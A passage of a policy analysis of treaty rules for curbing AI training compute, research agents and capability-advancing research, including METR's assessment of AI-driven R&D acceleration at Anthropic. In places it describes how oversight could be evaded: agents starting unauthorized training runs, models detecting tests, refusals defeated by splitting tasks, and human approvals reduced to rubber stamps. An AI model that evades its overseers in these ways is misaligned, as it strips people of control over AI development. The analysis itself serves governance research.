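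For automated AI research, the biggest gap is below the reporting threshold. Barnett earlier estimated that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took around 10²¹ FLOP or less to develop. A monitored data center with 10,000 H100s running at full speed could complete about 850 such experiments every day. Research agents could propose and launch all of them, and the training article wouldn't require a report on any. The draft does count "large-scale hyperparameter searches" (repeated training with different settings) as a single training run, so inspectors might add some of the experiments together. But several hundred tests of unrelated ideas would be harder to describe as one search. The draft leaves these to its separate ban on research that advances general capability.

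### How fast the ceiling weakens

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues assume, from historical trends, that the amount falls threefold each year. After *t* years, a model that first needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

This reaches 10²² when 3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years. After that, a model that once needed all the compute the ceiling allows could be trained with less than the reporting threshold.

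| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Chips that would take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4.2 | 10²² | 7.3 days | 0.16 |

The last column shows how far the limit on private chips would have to fall to keep the original two-year delay. After about two and a half years, the limit would be a single H100. The drafters concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

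Permitted runs also become more dangerous over time. On the threefold annual trend, an approved run at 10²⁴ FLOP would, after 4.2 years, produce a model that had once needed 10²⁶. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹. The November 2025 draft uses the same ceiling, but on the same trend, a run of that size in 2025 was equivalent to one about nine times as large in 2023.

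The threefold rate may be an underestimate. Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and at 60 the computing needed to match a model trained at the ceiling would fall below the reporting threshold in little more than a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated 7.2 times, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The drafters worry more about jumps, since steady progress would give inspectors time to notice.

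However, the trend comes from years in which companies spent freely on research. Experiments also need computing, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the possibility that limits on computing would slow algorithmic progress. Under this draft the effect would probably be partial, because sixteen unmonitored H100s have twice the capacity that about half of the studied innovations needed, and monitored data centers could still run small experiments. A ceiling alone would slow innovations that depend on very large tests much more than other innovations.

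Regulators could also keep lowering the thresholds. Miotti's text calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and requires a yearly review. In the November draft, the technical body would test models from approved runs to learn what a given amount of training could achieve. Its director-general could then change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it, so either could block a reduction that hurt its own industry. Each reduction would also bring more lawful work under review. By the third year of the threefold trend, regulators would have to start review below 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to keep pace, which is about seven hours on 16 H100s.

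Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on AI research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. This weakens the main attraction of a compute ceiling over a purpose rule, which is that a ceiling is easy to state and comparatively easy to check. Keeping the ceiling effective for years would require a second rule, on research, that is not easy to state or check.

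### Purpose returns through the exceptions

The thresholds apply regardless of a developer's aims, but the exceptions depend partly on them. Under the November draft, the technical body could make special arrangements for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoed an arrangement. Such an arrangement could permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval between 10²² and 10²⁴. The book's version requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council.

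Two runs with the same number of operations could then have different legal status because one of them was for medicine. Self-driving is perhaps the easiest case, since the training data would be mostly video and sensor readings from roads. Medicine is less clear. The hospital group might apply to train a language model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on patient notes, textbooks and a large amount of ordinary text, which the model would need in order to follow the notes. Reviewers could measure how much of the data was medical, but they would still need to forecast whether a model that can reason through a difficult diagnosis would also reason well about everything else. The drafters say that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

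Safety evaluations could be harder still. To find out whether someone could make a model dangerous, evaluators may train it further to bring out the dangerous ability. Their code, data and computing use could look just like those of a developer who wanted that ability. The differences would be who did the work, how they guarded the result and what they did with it afterwards.

The review of approved runs also has a purpose-based element. Scher and colleagues suggest that officials could examine training data to check that nobody is training a model for a dangerous task, such as automating AI research. A dataset full of experiment logs and research code would strongly suggest that purpose, but general programming data would be weak evidence because it improves a model's ability to write both research code and ordinary software.

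The draft also provides that unauthorized AI development beyond its compute limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors do not have to prove intent. This presumption could have serious consequences, because the draft permits states to take protective actions, up to military strikes as a last resort, against work aimed at superintelligence that breaches the training rules. A company that trained an unusually large weather model without permission would fall under the presumption. Protective actions must be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out a military strike on the company, but the definition offers no way to rebut the presumption.

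### A duty to declare

A weaker agreement could allow training runs of any size as long as large ones were declared and monitored. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, describes such an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computing in advance and let the other monitor it. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, offers this as a test case for thinking about verification, not as a finished design.

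National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare narrow reports of chip use with inventories of chips, and could ask for access to a site if the figures did not match. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a training run was medical or what its model might do. These requirements would not stop any lawful project, but developers would lose some secrecy and face some delay.

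The benefit would be warning, which Daley expects both governments to value only if neither believes that a short lead in AI would become permanent. A government that expected to win a permanent lead would have reason to hide its progress. Daley also argues that a warning would come too late if the developer had already trained and copied the model, so chips would have to report on their work during training.

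Even these modest reports could reveal a lot. A series of them might show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and gaps might show when a country's computing fails. Better analysis would help inspectors both to catch cheating and to spy. Daley thinks this could become self-defeating. A government that fears spying restricts what it shares, which makes its rival less certain of its compliance and leads the rival to demand more access. He proposes testing in advance how much information each monitoring method leaks, though he expects some leakage to be unavoidable.

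Scher and colleagues include a similar measure in their plan for reaching the full treaty in stages, as groundwork for a ban. In the second stage, the two countries would notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. This would reveal large runs in advance but cover only part of automated AI research, because the agents' small experiments would stay below the thresholds. As algorithms improved, some of the important training runs would need less compute and fall below the thresholds too.

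### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Supporters of compute limits mostly accept that the measure is indirect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents compute as a pragmatic proxy for risk because regulators can count it objectively and act on it early. It also points out that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Daley argues that a large training run is an industrial event that needs chips and power and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

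Barnett also argues for acting at the training stage because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. Inspectors would therefore have a large operation to find before a dangerous model exists, but many tiny ones afterwards. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, since a government might be unable to prove to others that it had destroyed every copy.

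Governments have written compute thresholds into law to trigger duties, not to ban training. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and places additional obligations on its developer. An American reporting rule at 10²⁶ FLOP no longer applies because the government revoked the executive order behind it. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither threshold imposes any duty on inference.

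The critics' main objection is to that omission. Developers can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or connecting it to tools and memory. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a system that uses much more inference. These figures are illustrative, but the second is exactly the draft's ceiling. The draft also excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, considers fixed thresholds shortsighted because the link between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, while Ansari would keep them as a first screen for models that need closer attention.

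Barnett answers that dangerous amounts of inference may also need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. If they do not, he accepts that governments might have to monitor inference as well. Ansari's survey suggests this would be difficult between rival states. It rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. Fifteen already have some commercial technology in production, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself and wanted to cheat.

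The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, raises a more basic objection. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons, so the arms-control practice of counting and capping does not suit it, and that countries are really competing over inputs such as computing, chip factories, talent and energy. The objection applies more to a cap on AI systems than to this draft, which counts one of those inputs. It does identify a real drawback, though. Countries want computing for hospitals, factories and armies as well as for frontier models, so a rule that opens every sizable cluster to foreign inspectors would affect far more than the work it aims to stop.

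The draft agreement lets people keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. If a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, according to the draft, governments would have to control inference as well as training. The limit on private chips would not stop people from running such a model. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest openly released models at around one terabyte, and 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold 1.28 terabytes.

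## A ban on running research agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement limits how people make models but mostly leaves them free to run the ones they have. A ban on research agents would limit how people run models, covering both the inference that produces research ideas and code and the tool calls that let an agent edit files and launch experiments. The best-known wording for such a ban so far comes from short statements of principle, which describe a danger but not what an inspector should look for.

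### Red lines on self-improvement

In this debate, a red line is a prohibition that no benefit can outweigh. In 2024 a group of scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners, called for one on AI systems that improve AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their proposal as a ban on any AI improving itself or another AI "without explicit human approval and assistance". Elsewhere the paper shortens this to a system improving "itself". The shorter version might miss an agent that runs on one model and helps train its successor, since the successor is a different model.

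The word "assistance" also matters, because a manager who approved a project and then left the agents to work alone would hardly have assisted them.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on September 22, 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and over 50 organizations signed it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website that explains the campaign, describes the red line on autonomous self-replication as one against "an AI system copying or improving itself without human approval". According to the post, this is easier to define than a line against AI systems seeking power, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Copying is easier to identify than improvement, because a copied model has the same hash as the original, while an improvement shows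 up only in tests, and a changed model may do better on some tasks and worse on others.

The post also separates bad uses of AI from bad behavior by AI, which a system must avoid even when a user asks for it. Developers would have to prove in advance that their system will not engage in such behavior, and the post concedes that developers of current language models probably can't. If governments applied that standard strictly to self-improvement, they would have to ban every capable coding agent, even those whose logs showed no violations.

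Clymer and colleagues wanted something that developers could act on. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they proposed four measures for frontier developers:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over the work
- have robust tools to detect internal agents that badly misuse computing, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs
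- quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research
- secure their critical software against theft by outsiders, staff and AI systems

None of these would ban research agents. The second comes closest to a rule an inspector could check from logs, since an unauthorized training run would appear as a scheduler entry with no matching approval.

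The paper attaches the first two measures to a threshold, the point at which agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A laboratory reaches it when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to the number of staff, and agents multiply each person's output by *m*, giving up the agents reduces output by a fraction 1 − 1/*m*. The layoffs reduce it by 1/2, so the laboratory crosses the threshold when *m* exceeds 2. Logs do not contain *m*, because nobody runs the same laboratory both with and without agents.

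The other two measures belong to a higher threshold, at which agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little computing and little human help. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little computing" means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training, which can still be a very large amount. Judging whether agents could do this requires a forecast. Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds communication tools and not triggers for action, so it would be unfair to judge them as legal tests, but they don't give drafters the trigger a law may need.

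Two American organizations took up the problem again in 2026. The closest the RAND paper comes to drawing a line is its finding that people still set the research agenda in every disclosed case. Sarma and colleagues also treat research agents as a security problem, because these agents have insider access to a laboratory's code, data and models, and an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. That would be a reason to log what agents do even in a country that does not want to slow research.

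In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations are a promising basis for drawing that line because an inspector can check which tools a model may call. However, the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but no consensus on its form.

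### What the laboratories count

How much a ban on research agents would stop depends on how much work the agents already do, and the laboratories measure that in different ways. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its software, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself*. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development. The company's definition, reported in Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, is that Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, while people still supervise it.

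The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that people direct and that can finish clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's claim is about how difficult a task its system can do, while Anthropic's figure is a share of the company's work, so the two don't show which company has automated more.

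Mint found the same disagreement over what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some companies include any AI feedback on model improvement, while others include only AI that pursues improvement fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, notes that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A treaty that adopted the broader definition would therefore ban this practice, which predates most of the current concern about it.

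### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Staff from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

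Outsiders can follow part of this, largely through Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's most recent figure was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October.

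The cause of the speedup is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that Anthropic did not get it by scaling up training compute faster than before. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, but with a lot of uncertainty. In polls, employees gave much more dramatic answers, and those with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered on Slack with little effort and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May about a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

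If *m* = 12, giving up agents would cost 92% of output, and Anthropic would have passed the threshold in *Bare Minimum Mitigations* long ago. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.8, which is just under the threshold. But the pace of progress also depends on computing power, so AI could have multiplied staff output by more than 1.8. The best available evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic has passed the threshold.

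The index behind METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

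Most readers can't check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup risked giving others a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

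Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who point to the redactions or attribute the gains to rising spending on compute. METR's published finding on compute concerns growth in training compute, so it doesn't by itself rule out that more compute for experiments contributed to the gains.

People with the same private data also read it differently. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July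 models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has. Enforcing a ban that took effect when AI doubled the pace of research would require resolving this dispute.

METR did see some records that would be useful for a narrower rule. According to thezvi's extracts, it was given lines of code, pull requests (proposed changes to the code), spending on agent inference over time and about 15 staff interviews, though Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive. Treaty inspectors would need a right to obtain such records from companies that had not invited them.

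### Three possible rules

Suppose a drafter tries to turn the red lines into law and comes up with three alternatives:

- a code-and-jobs rule, under which no listed model may change training code or submit training jobs
- an inference cap, under which a frontier developer's internal agents may use only a set share of its inference compute
- an authorization rule, under which no AI may do AI research without human authorization

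| Case | Code-and-jobs rule | Inference cap | Authorization rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to "lower our training costs", a laboratory's agent writes an optimizer and launches 20 test runs | Breach | Counts toward the cap | Depends on whether the instruction authorized the runs |
| The agent writes the same optimizer, and an engineer pastes it in and launches the runs | No breach | Counts toward the cap | Probably no breach |
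| A bank's agent retrains a fraud detector every night | Breach | Outside the rule | Depends on whether retraining is research |
| A laboratory's agent answers staff questions about payroll | No breach | Counts toward the cap | No breach |

The table assumes that every agent runs on a listed model.

### Training code and training jobs

An inspector could check the code-and-jobs rule more directly from logs than any of the other rules. The inspector would compare the hash of the model on the inference server, the tool call that edited a file or launched a job, and the matching entry in the code history or the scheduler. If a listed model ran at 14:02, edited the training loop at 14:03 and submitted a job at 14:05, the laboratory has breached the rule, regardless of the purpose of the work.

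The wording still needs work. "Training code" could mean everything in certain folders, which is easy to check, but an agent working outside them could improve the data or the chip software and get much the same benefit. Schedulers don't identify which jobs are training, and the classifiers that infer this make mistakes. A ban on submitting any job would avoid that problem, but it would also stop agents from running an ordinary data analysis. The list of models also has a gap, because a little fine-tuning gives a listed model a new hash. The rule would have to cover models derived from listed ones, and a developer might not admit where a model came from.

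A much bigger gap is that people can submit the experiments an agent prepares. If an agent prepares 200 experiments a day and an engineer needs 30 seconds to submit each one, the engineer spends 100 minutes a day on submissions and the laboratory keeps nearly all of its automation. A drafter could respond by banning anyone from submitting code that a listed model wrote. At Anthropic that would stop most software work, and nobody could reliably tell from logs who wrote a passage after an engineer had retyped half of it.

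The rule would also catch a lot of lawful work. The bank would lose its nightly retraining, and the hospital group could no longer let its agent test the optimizer. But the rule would stop something laboratories already do. Financial Express reports that when Anthropic asked Claude to make training code run faster, the speedup rose from 3 times in mid-2025 to 52 times. Under the rule, a person would at least have to act as an intermediary between Claude and the training system.

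### A cap on inference

Anyone with complete usage records could calculate the share of a company's inference that its internal agents use by dividing their chip-hours by the company's total inference chip-hours. Anthropic was able to give METR figures for its spending on agent inference, so at least one laboratory already tracks something close to its agents' chip-hours.

Drafters would have to set some accounting rules in advance. A laboratory might sell inference to a subsidiary and call it a customer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and then trains on the scores, uses a lot of inference. If those attempts counted toward total inference but not toward agent use, the laboratory could give its agents more chips. Tax authorities routinely deal with such questions, and once the terms are defined, regulators can use a log to determine whether a company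 complied.

That holds only if the cap covers every internal agent, even one that answers payroll questions. If it covered only research agents, someone would have to sort sessions by subject, which raises the same difficulties as content classifiers.

The cap's main weakness is how much it would allow. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for inference and the cap is 5%, or 5,000 chips. Sixteen H100s can hold the largest openly released models, so 5,000 could hold about 312 copies of one. If each copy served 30 agents at once, more than 9,000 agents could legally run around the clock. If the company doubled its inference capacity to serve more customers, the number of chips it could use for agents would double too. A fixed limit on the number of chips would prevent that, but agents would still get more done on the same chips each time the company switched to a better model.

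### Human authorization

The authorization rule is closest to the red lines and sounds like an activity rule, since a log can show whether an approval exists. It is less clear whether the approval has to cover a project, an experiment or a single edit. In the table's first case, "lower our training costs" might authorize the optimizer, or only a cheaper, more routine change that the manager had in mind.

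Frequent approvals soon become a formality. A data center with 10,000 H100s could run 850 small experiments a day. One reviewer working eight hours would have 34 seconds for each, and ten-minute reviews would take about 18 full-time people. An inspector who found approvals logged every 34 seconds would have good reason to think that nobody had read the code, but could not tell from the log how long a proper review should take.

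A drafter can avoid this with a literal rule, such as one requiring a named person to sign the hash of the exact code before each job starts. A log would then settle every case, but a signature would satisfy the law without showing that the signer understood the code. Clymer and colleagues write that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear, and their first measure, that developers fully understand how their systems work, requires much more than a signature. They also warn developers against relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it, which a tired reviewer with 850 approvals to get through would be tempted to do.

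"Research" is also hard to define. A definition that includes every suggested line of code would cover nearly all programming at these companies, while one limited to work that an AI does on its own initiative would cover almost nothing that a laboratory has disclosed. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic's 26% consists of tasks that start with a person's prompt, and OpenAI's intern works under human direction. A reasonable court might find that people had authorized all of this work.

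That may be why the authorization rule has the widest support. Amar Ujala's *एआई खुद अपनी अगली पीढ़ी बनाएगा तो कौन रोकेगा?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed that nobody pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. The company says such self-improvement is not yet possible, so the proposal would not require it to stop anything today. In Hyperdimensional's essay, the OpenAI employee supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but worries that fear of self-improvement will lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease.

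A ban on something that nobody yet does is easier to agree on, and it restricts little lawful work. But laboratories will probably shift from assistance to autonomy gradually, as people write shorter prompts and check less of the output, and no single log entry will show when a laboratory made the change.

### Why inference is harder to police than training

All three rules work only on machines that inspectors can see. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says this matters more for inference than for training. Inference needs relatively few chips, so monitoring its content would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually every relevant cluster. Reviews of training code can do some good with less coverage, because the largest clusters are the easiest to find.

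A training run also leaves a model that inspectors can test for abilities it shouldn't have, whereas a session with a research agent may leave a paragraph describing a better optimizer, and anyone who reads it can take the idea to another site. Smaller models that run on consumer hardware make enforcement even harder, because the idea might come from a machine that inspectors wouldn't think to visit.

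This mattered less while models were poor researchers. The institute's draft exempts existing models because in August 2025 they seemed to offer little help toward superintelligence, and METR's findings suggest this was a fair view at the time. METR took the period up to October 2025 as its slow baseline, and it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration late that year.

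The view looks much weaker for the models of late 2026. If METR is right, most of a twofold speedup now comes from AI. A company that lets its model lead 26% of research tasks, even under supervision, has arguably reached the point where the draft would control inference too. But this evidence comes from one company, whose skilled staff used unreleased models and a great deal of computing power. A small group with a copy of the same model might get much less from it.

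The date a treaty takes effect therefore matters a great deal. If governments had signed the draft in August 2025, "existing models" would have meant systems that were not yet much help. If they signed it at the end of 2026, the same words would protect the models that METR credits with the speedup.

### Lists of approved models

Inspectors could control which models a chip may run, without having to check what people ask those models. Scher describes three ways to do this: an allowlist of approved models, a list of forbidden models, or a limit on model size. He leans toward the allowlist because it is hard to prove that a given model cannot do restricted research.

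Checking models by hash also favors an allowlist over a blocklist. Anyone could get around a blocklist by changing one parameter, which would give the model a new hash. This would not work against an allowlist, because chips would run only models whose hashes were on it. A record that a chip ran an unlisted model would show a breach without any inquiry into what the model was doing.

Officials would instead make the judgment when they approve a model. Developers could try to qualify by filtering research material out of the training data, making the model "unlearn" that material, training it to refuse research requests, or testing that it can't do research. According to Scher, all of these methods have significant robustness problems. A model that refuses research requests might comply when a user splits the work into harmless-looking pieces. Users can also give an approved model new tools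 or let it reason for longer without changing its hash.

An allowlist would also burden ordinary users. If the hospital group fine-tuned an approved model on its radiology reports, the resulting model would have a new hash and need a new approval. Thousands of organizations make similar changes. Officials might approve small modifications automatically, but someone could also use fine-tuning to restore an ability that a developer had tried to remove.

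Chips would have to prove which model they were running, which Scher expects to be difficult because the hardware and software are proprietary. The nearest precedent he finds is digital rights management, the technology publishers use to prevent copying of films and music, and it has a poor record. Like the other rules, an allowlist would do nothing about unmonitored chips.

### Models that cannot do AI research

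Governments could also try to stop developers from building models capable of AI research. In Scher's example, no more than 5% of a model's training data may be code, and the finished model must score below a set level on AI research benchmarks.

The 5% limit on code in training data looks like an activity rule, since anyone with the data can measure the share. The result still depends on what counts as code, and a mathematics textbook with worked algorithms or a forum thread about a software bug could be classified either way. Inspectors would also need proof that the developer trained on the data it showed them, and Scher thinks the methods for this need more research. As with the inference cap, the amount allowed grows with the total. A training set of 10 trillion tokens could include 500 billion tokens of code, and one of 20 trillion could include a trillion.

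The benchmark limit tests ability directly, but a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Even if evaluators fine-tune the model to bring out hidden skill, nobody can currently establish an upper bound on what it can do. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The limit would harm lawful users more than any of the other rules would, because a model that is bad at writing AI research code will probably be bad at writing other code. Most people who use AI to program don't work on AI research, and they would lose a tool that many of them use every day.

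None of this would affect models that can already automate research. For those, Scher suggests preventing the spread of their parameters, since someone who wanted to automate banned research would usually need both a capable model and unmonitored chips. The measures he lists are better security at AI companies, rules on open model releases and company policies against proliferation. The closest international precedent he cites is the 2013 addition of "intrusion software" to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement on export controls. He doubts that company security would hold against a well-resourced state, which is also the kind of actor most able to run a stolen model in a data center that inspectors haven't found.

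## A ban on research that advances general AI capability

A laboratory could get around a ban on research agents by having an engineer submit the agent's work. That workaround would fail under a ban on the research itself, which would apply whether a person or an AI model designed a better optimizer. But someone would have to decide which research the ban covers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written two versions of such a ban, both numbered Article VIII. One is in the treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the other is in the November 2025 draft, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still uses as the institute's example of an agreement. Both call the work they cover "restricted research" but define it differently.

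### Two versions of the same article

The book's version is a list. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, research is restricted if it meets any one of five conditions:

- it improves the methods used to create frontier models, in a way that would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- it concerns training that is spread over many sites, or training methods suited to widely available hardware
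- it explores kinds of AI other than machine learning
- it advances the manufacture of AI chips
- it designs faster or more efficient AI chips

The first condition is broad because Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* defines the methods to include network designs, optimizers, training algorithms and even data selection.

The November draft by Scher and colleagues restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine the checks on compliance. It then gives four examples, which largely match the book's list without the third condition. The example on training methods covers only improvements to general-purpose systems that would "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed. The draft also exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance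 general cognitive capabilities.

Sorted by the three purpose tests, the two versions compare as follows.

| Clause | Book's treaty | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Overall limit | None | Expected effect, on progress toward superintelligence or on verification |
| Training methods | Field, plus an expected improvement of any size | Field, plus a large expected improvement |
| Training across many sites | Field | Field, plus expected effect (would allow development outside monitored sites) or aim (built to evade the compute thresholds) |
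| AI other than machine learning | Field | No separate clause, so only the overall limit applies |
| Chip design and manufacture | Field, plus an expected improvement | The same |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt by field, unless the expected effect is to advance general capability |

The ban depends very little on a researcher's aim. Motives could matter under the clause about evading the thresholds, but even there an inspector might look only at the method's design. The book's treaty defines banned research mostly by field, which reviewers can judge from code and documents. The November draft narrows the ban by adding forecasts to the test, so it would prohibit fewer harmless projects but leave more room for dispute.

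The chip clauses would probably cause a dispute. The November draft restricts "only" research that exceeds its overall limit, but lists chip design as an example. A chipmaker could say that its modest improvement does not bring superintelligence closer. An inspector could answer that the drafters listed chip design because they had already decided that such work brings superintelligence closer.

### Four projects under both versions

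| Project | Book's treaty | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| An optimizer that cuts training compute by 30% | Restricted | Restricted only if reviewers call the saving dramatic |
| A medical model that needs a new training method | Restricted | Exempt unless the method would advance general AI |
| Interpretability work that turns out to speed up training | Restricted once the speedup is known | Restricted if the speedup is large enough |
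| A more efficient AI chip for phones | Restricted | Listed, but open to the chipmaker's argument |

**The optimizer.** Under the book's treaty, the hospital group and the frontier laboratory would both be doing restricted research, because any expected gain in efficiency is enough. The November draft does not quantify "dramatically". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports how much computing several well-known improvements save when training small language models. Most, including the choice of optimizer, saved less than a factor of two. If "dramatically" meant halving the computing, researchers could lawfully make most improvements of this kind one at a time.

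Seven savings of 30% would cut the computing needed about twelvefold if they multiplied in full, but they probably wouldn't, because improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got a 7.9-fold saving when they combined the improvements they had tested, while multiplying the separate results had predicted 21.7-fold. Even a 7.9-fold saving is a large gain to reach through lawful steps, and the November draft has no rule for adding separate projects together.

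Suppose the hospital group has few labelled scans and invents a way for its model to learn mostly from unlabelled ones. The book's treaty would cover this as an improved training method, whatever its medical purpose. The November draft exempts the work unless the method would also advance general AI, so reviewers might ask whether it would help a language model learn from less text. The surest way to find out is to train a language model with it, which is the kind of experiment the ban is meant to prevent. If the group used only known methods, neither version of Article VIII would cover its model, though the limits on training compute would still apply.

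**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a trained model, often to check whether the model is safe. Suppose a group finds that some calculations in each training step change almost nothing, and that skipping them cuts the cost of training by 40%. Under either version, the project was lawful when it began, but its result may not be. Article IX in both drafts provides secure channels for reporting such "inadvertent discoveries". If officials then banned the finding, the group could not publish it.

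Neither version exempts safety research by name, even though the November draft would lift the halt only under conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The halt could last longer if researchers avoided looking closely at training for fear of finding something illegal.

Both versions include chip design partly because a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity, which makes it easier to hide. The definition of AI chips includes the small processors that run AI features in phones, so a designer trying to extend battery life would need to deal with the treaty's officials. Exempting phone chips would also carry risks, since people can connect large numbers of cheap chips.

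Both versions exclude prompting from their definition of frontier methods, so a laboratory could make its AI research agents much better by improving their instructions and tools without meeting the first of the book's conditions. The November draft's commentary accepts that the ban would have to cover algorithms used in inference, so officials might apply the overall limit to such work, although the commentary's list of examples doesn't mention it.

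### Controlled research, banned research and who decides

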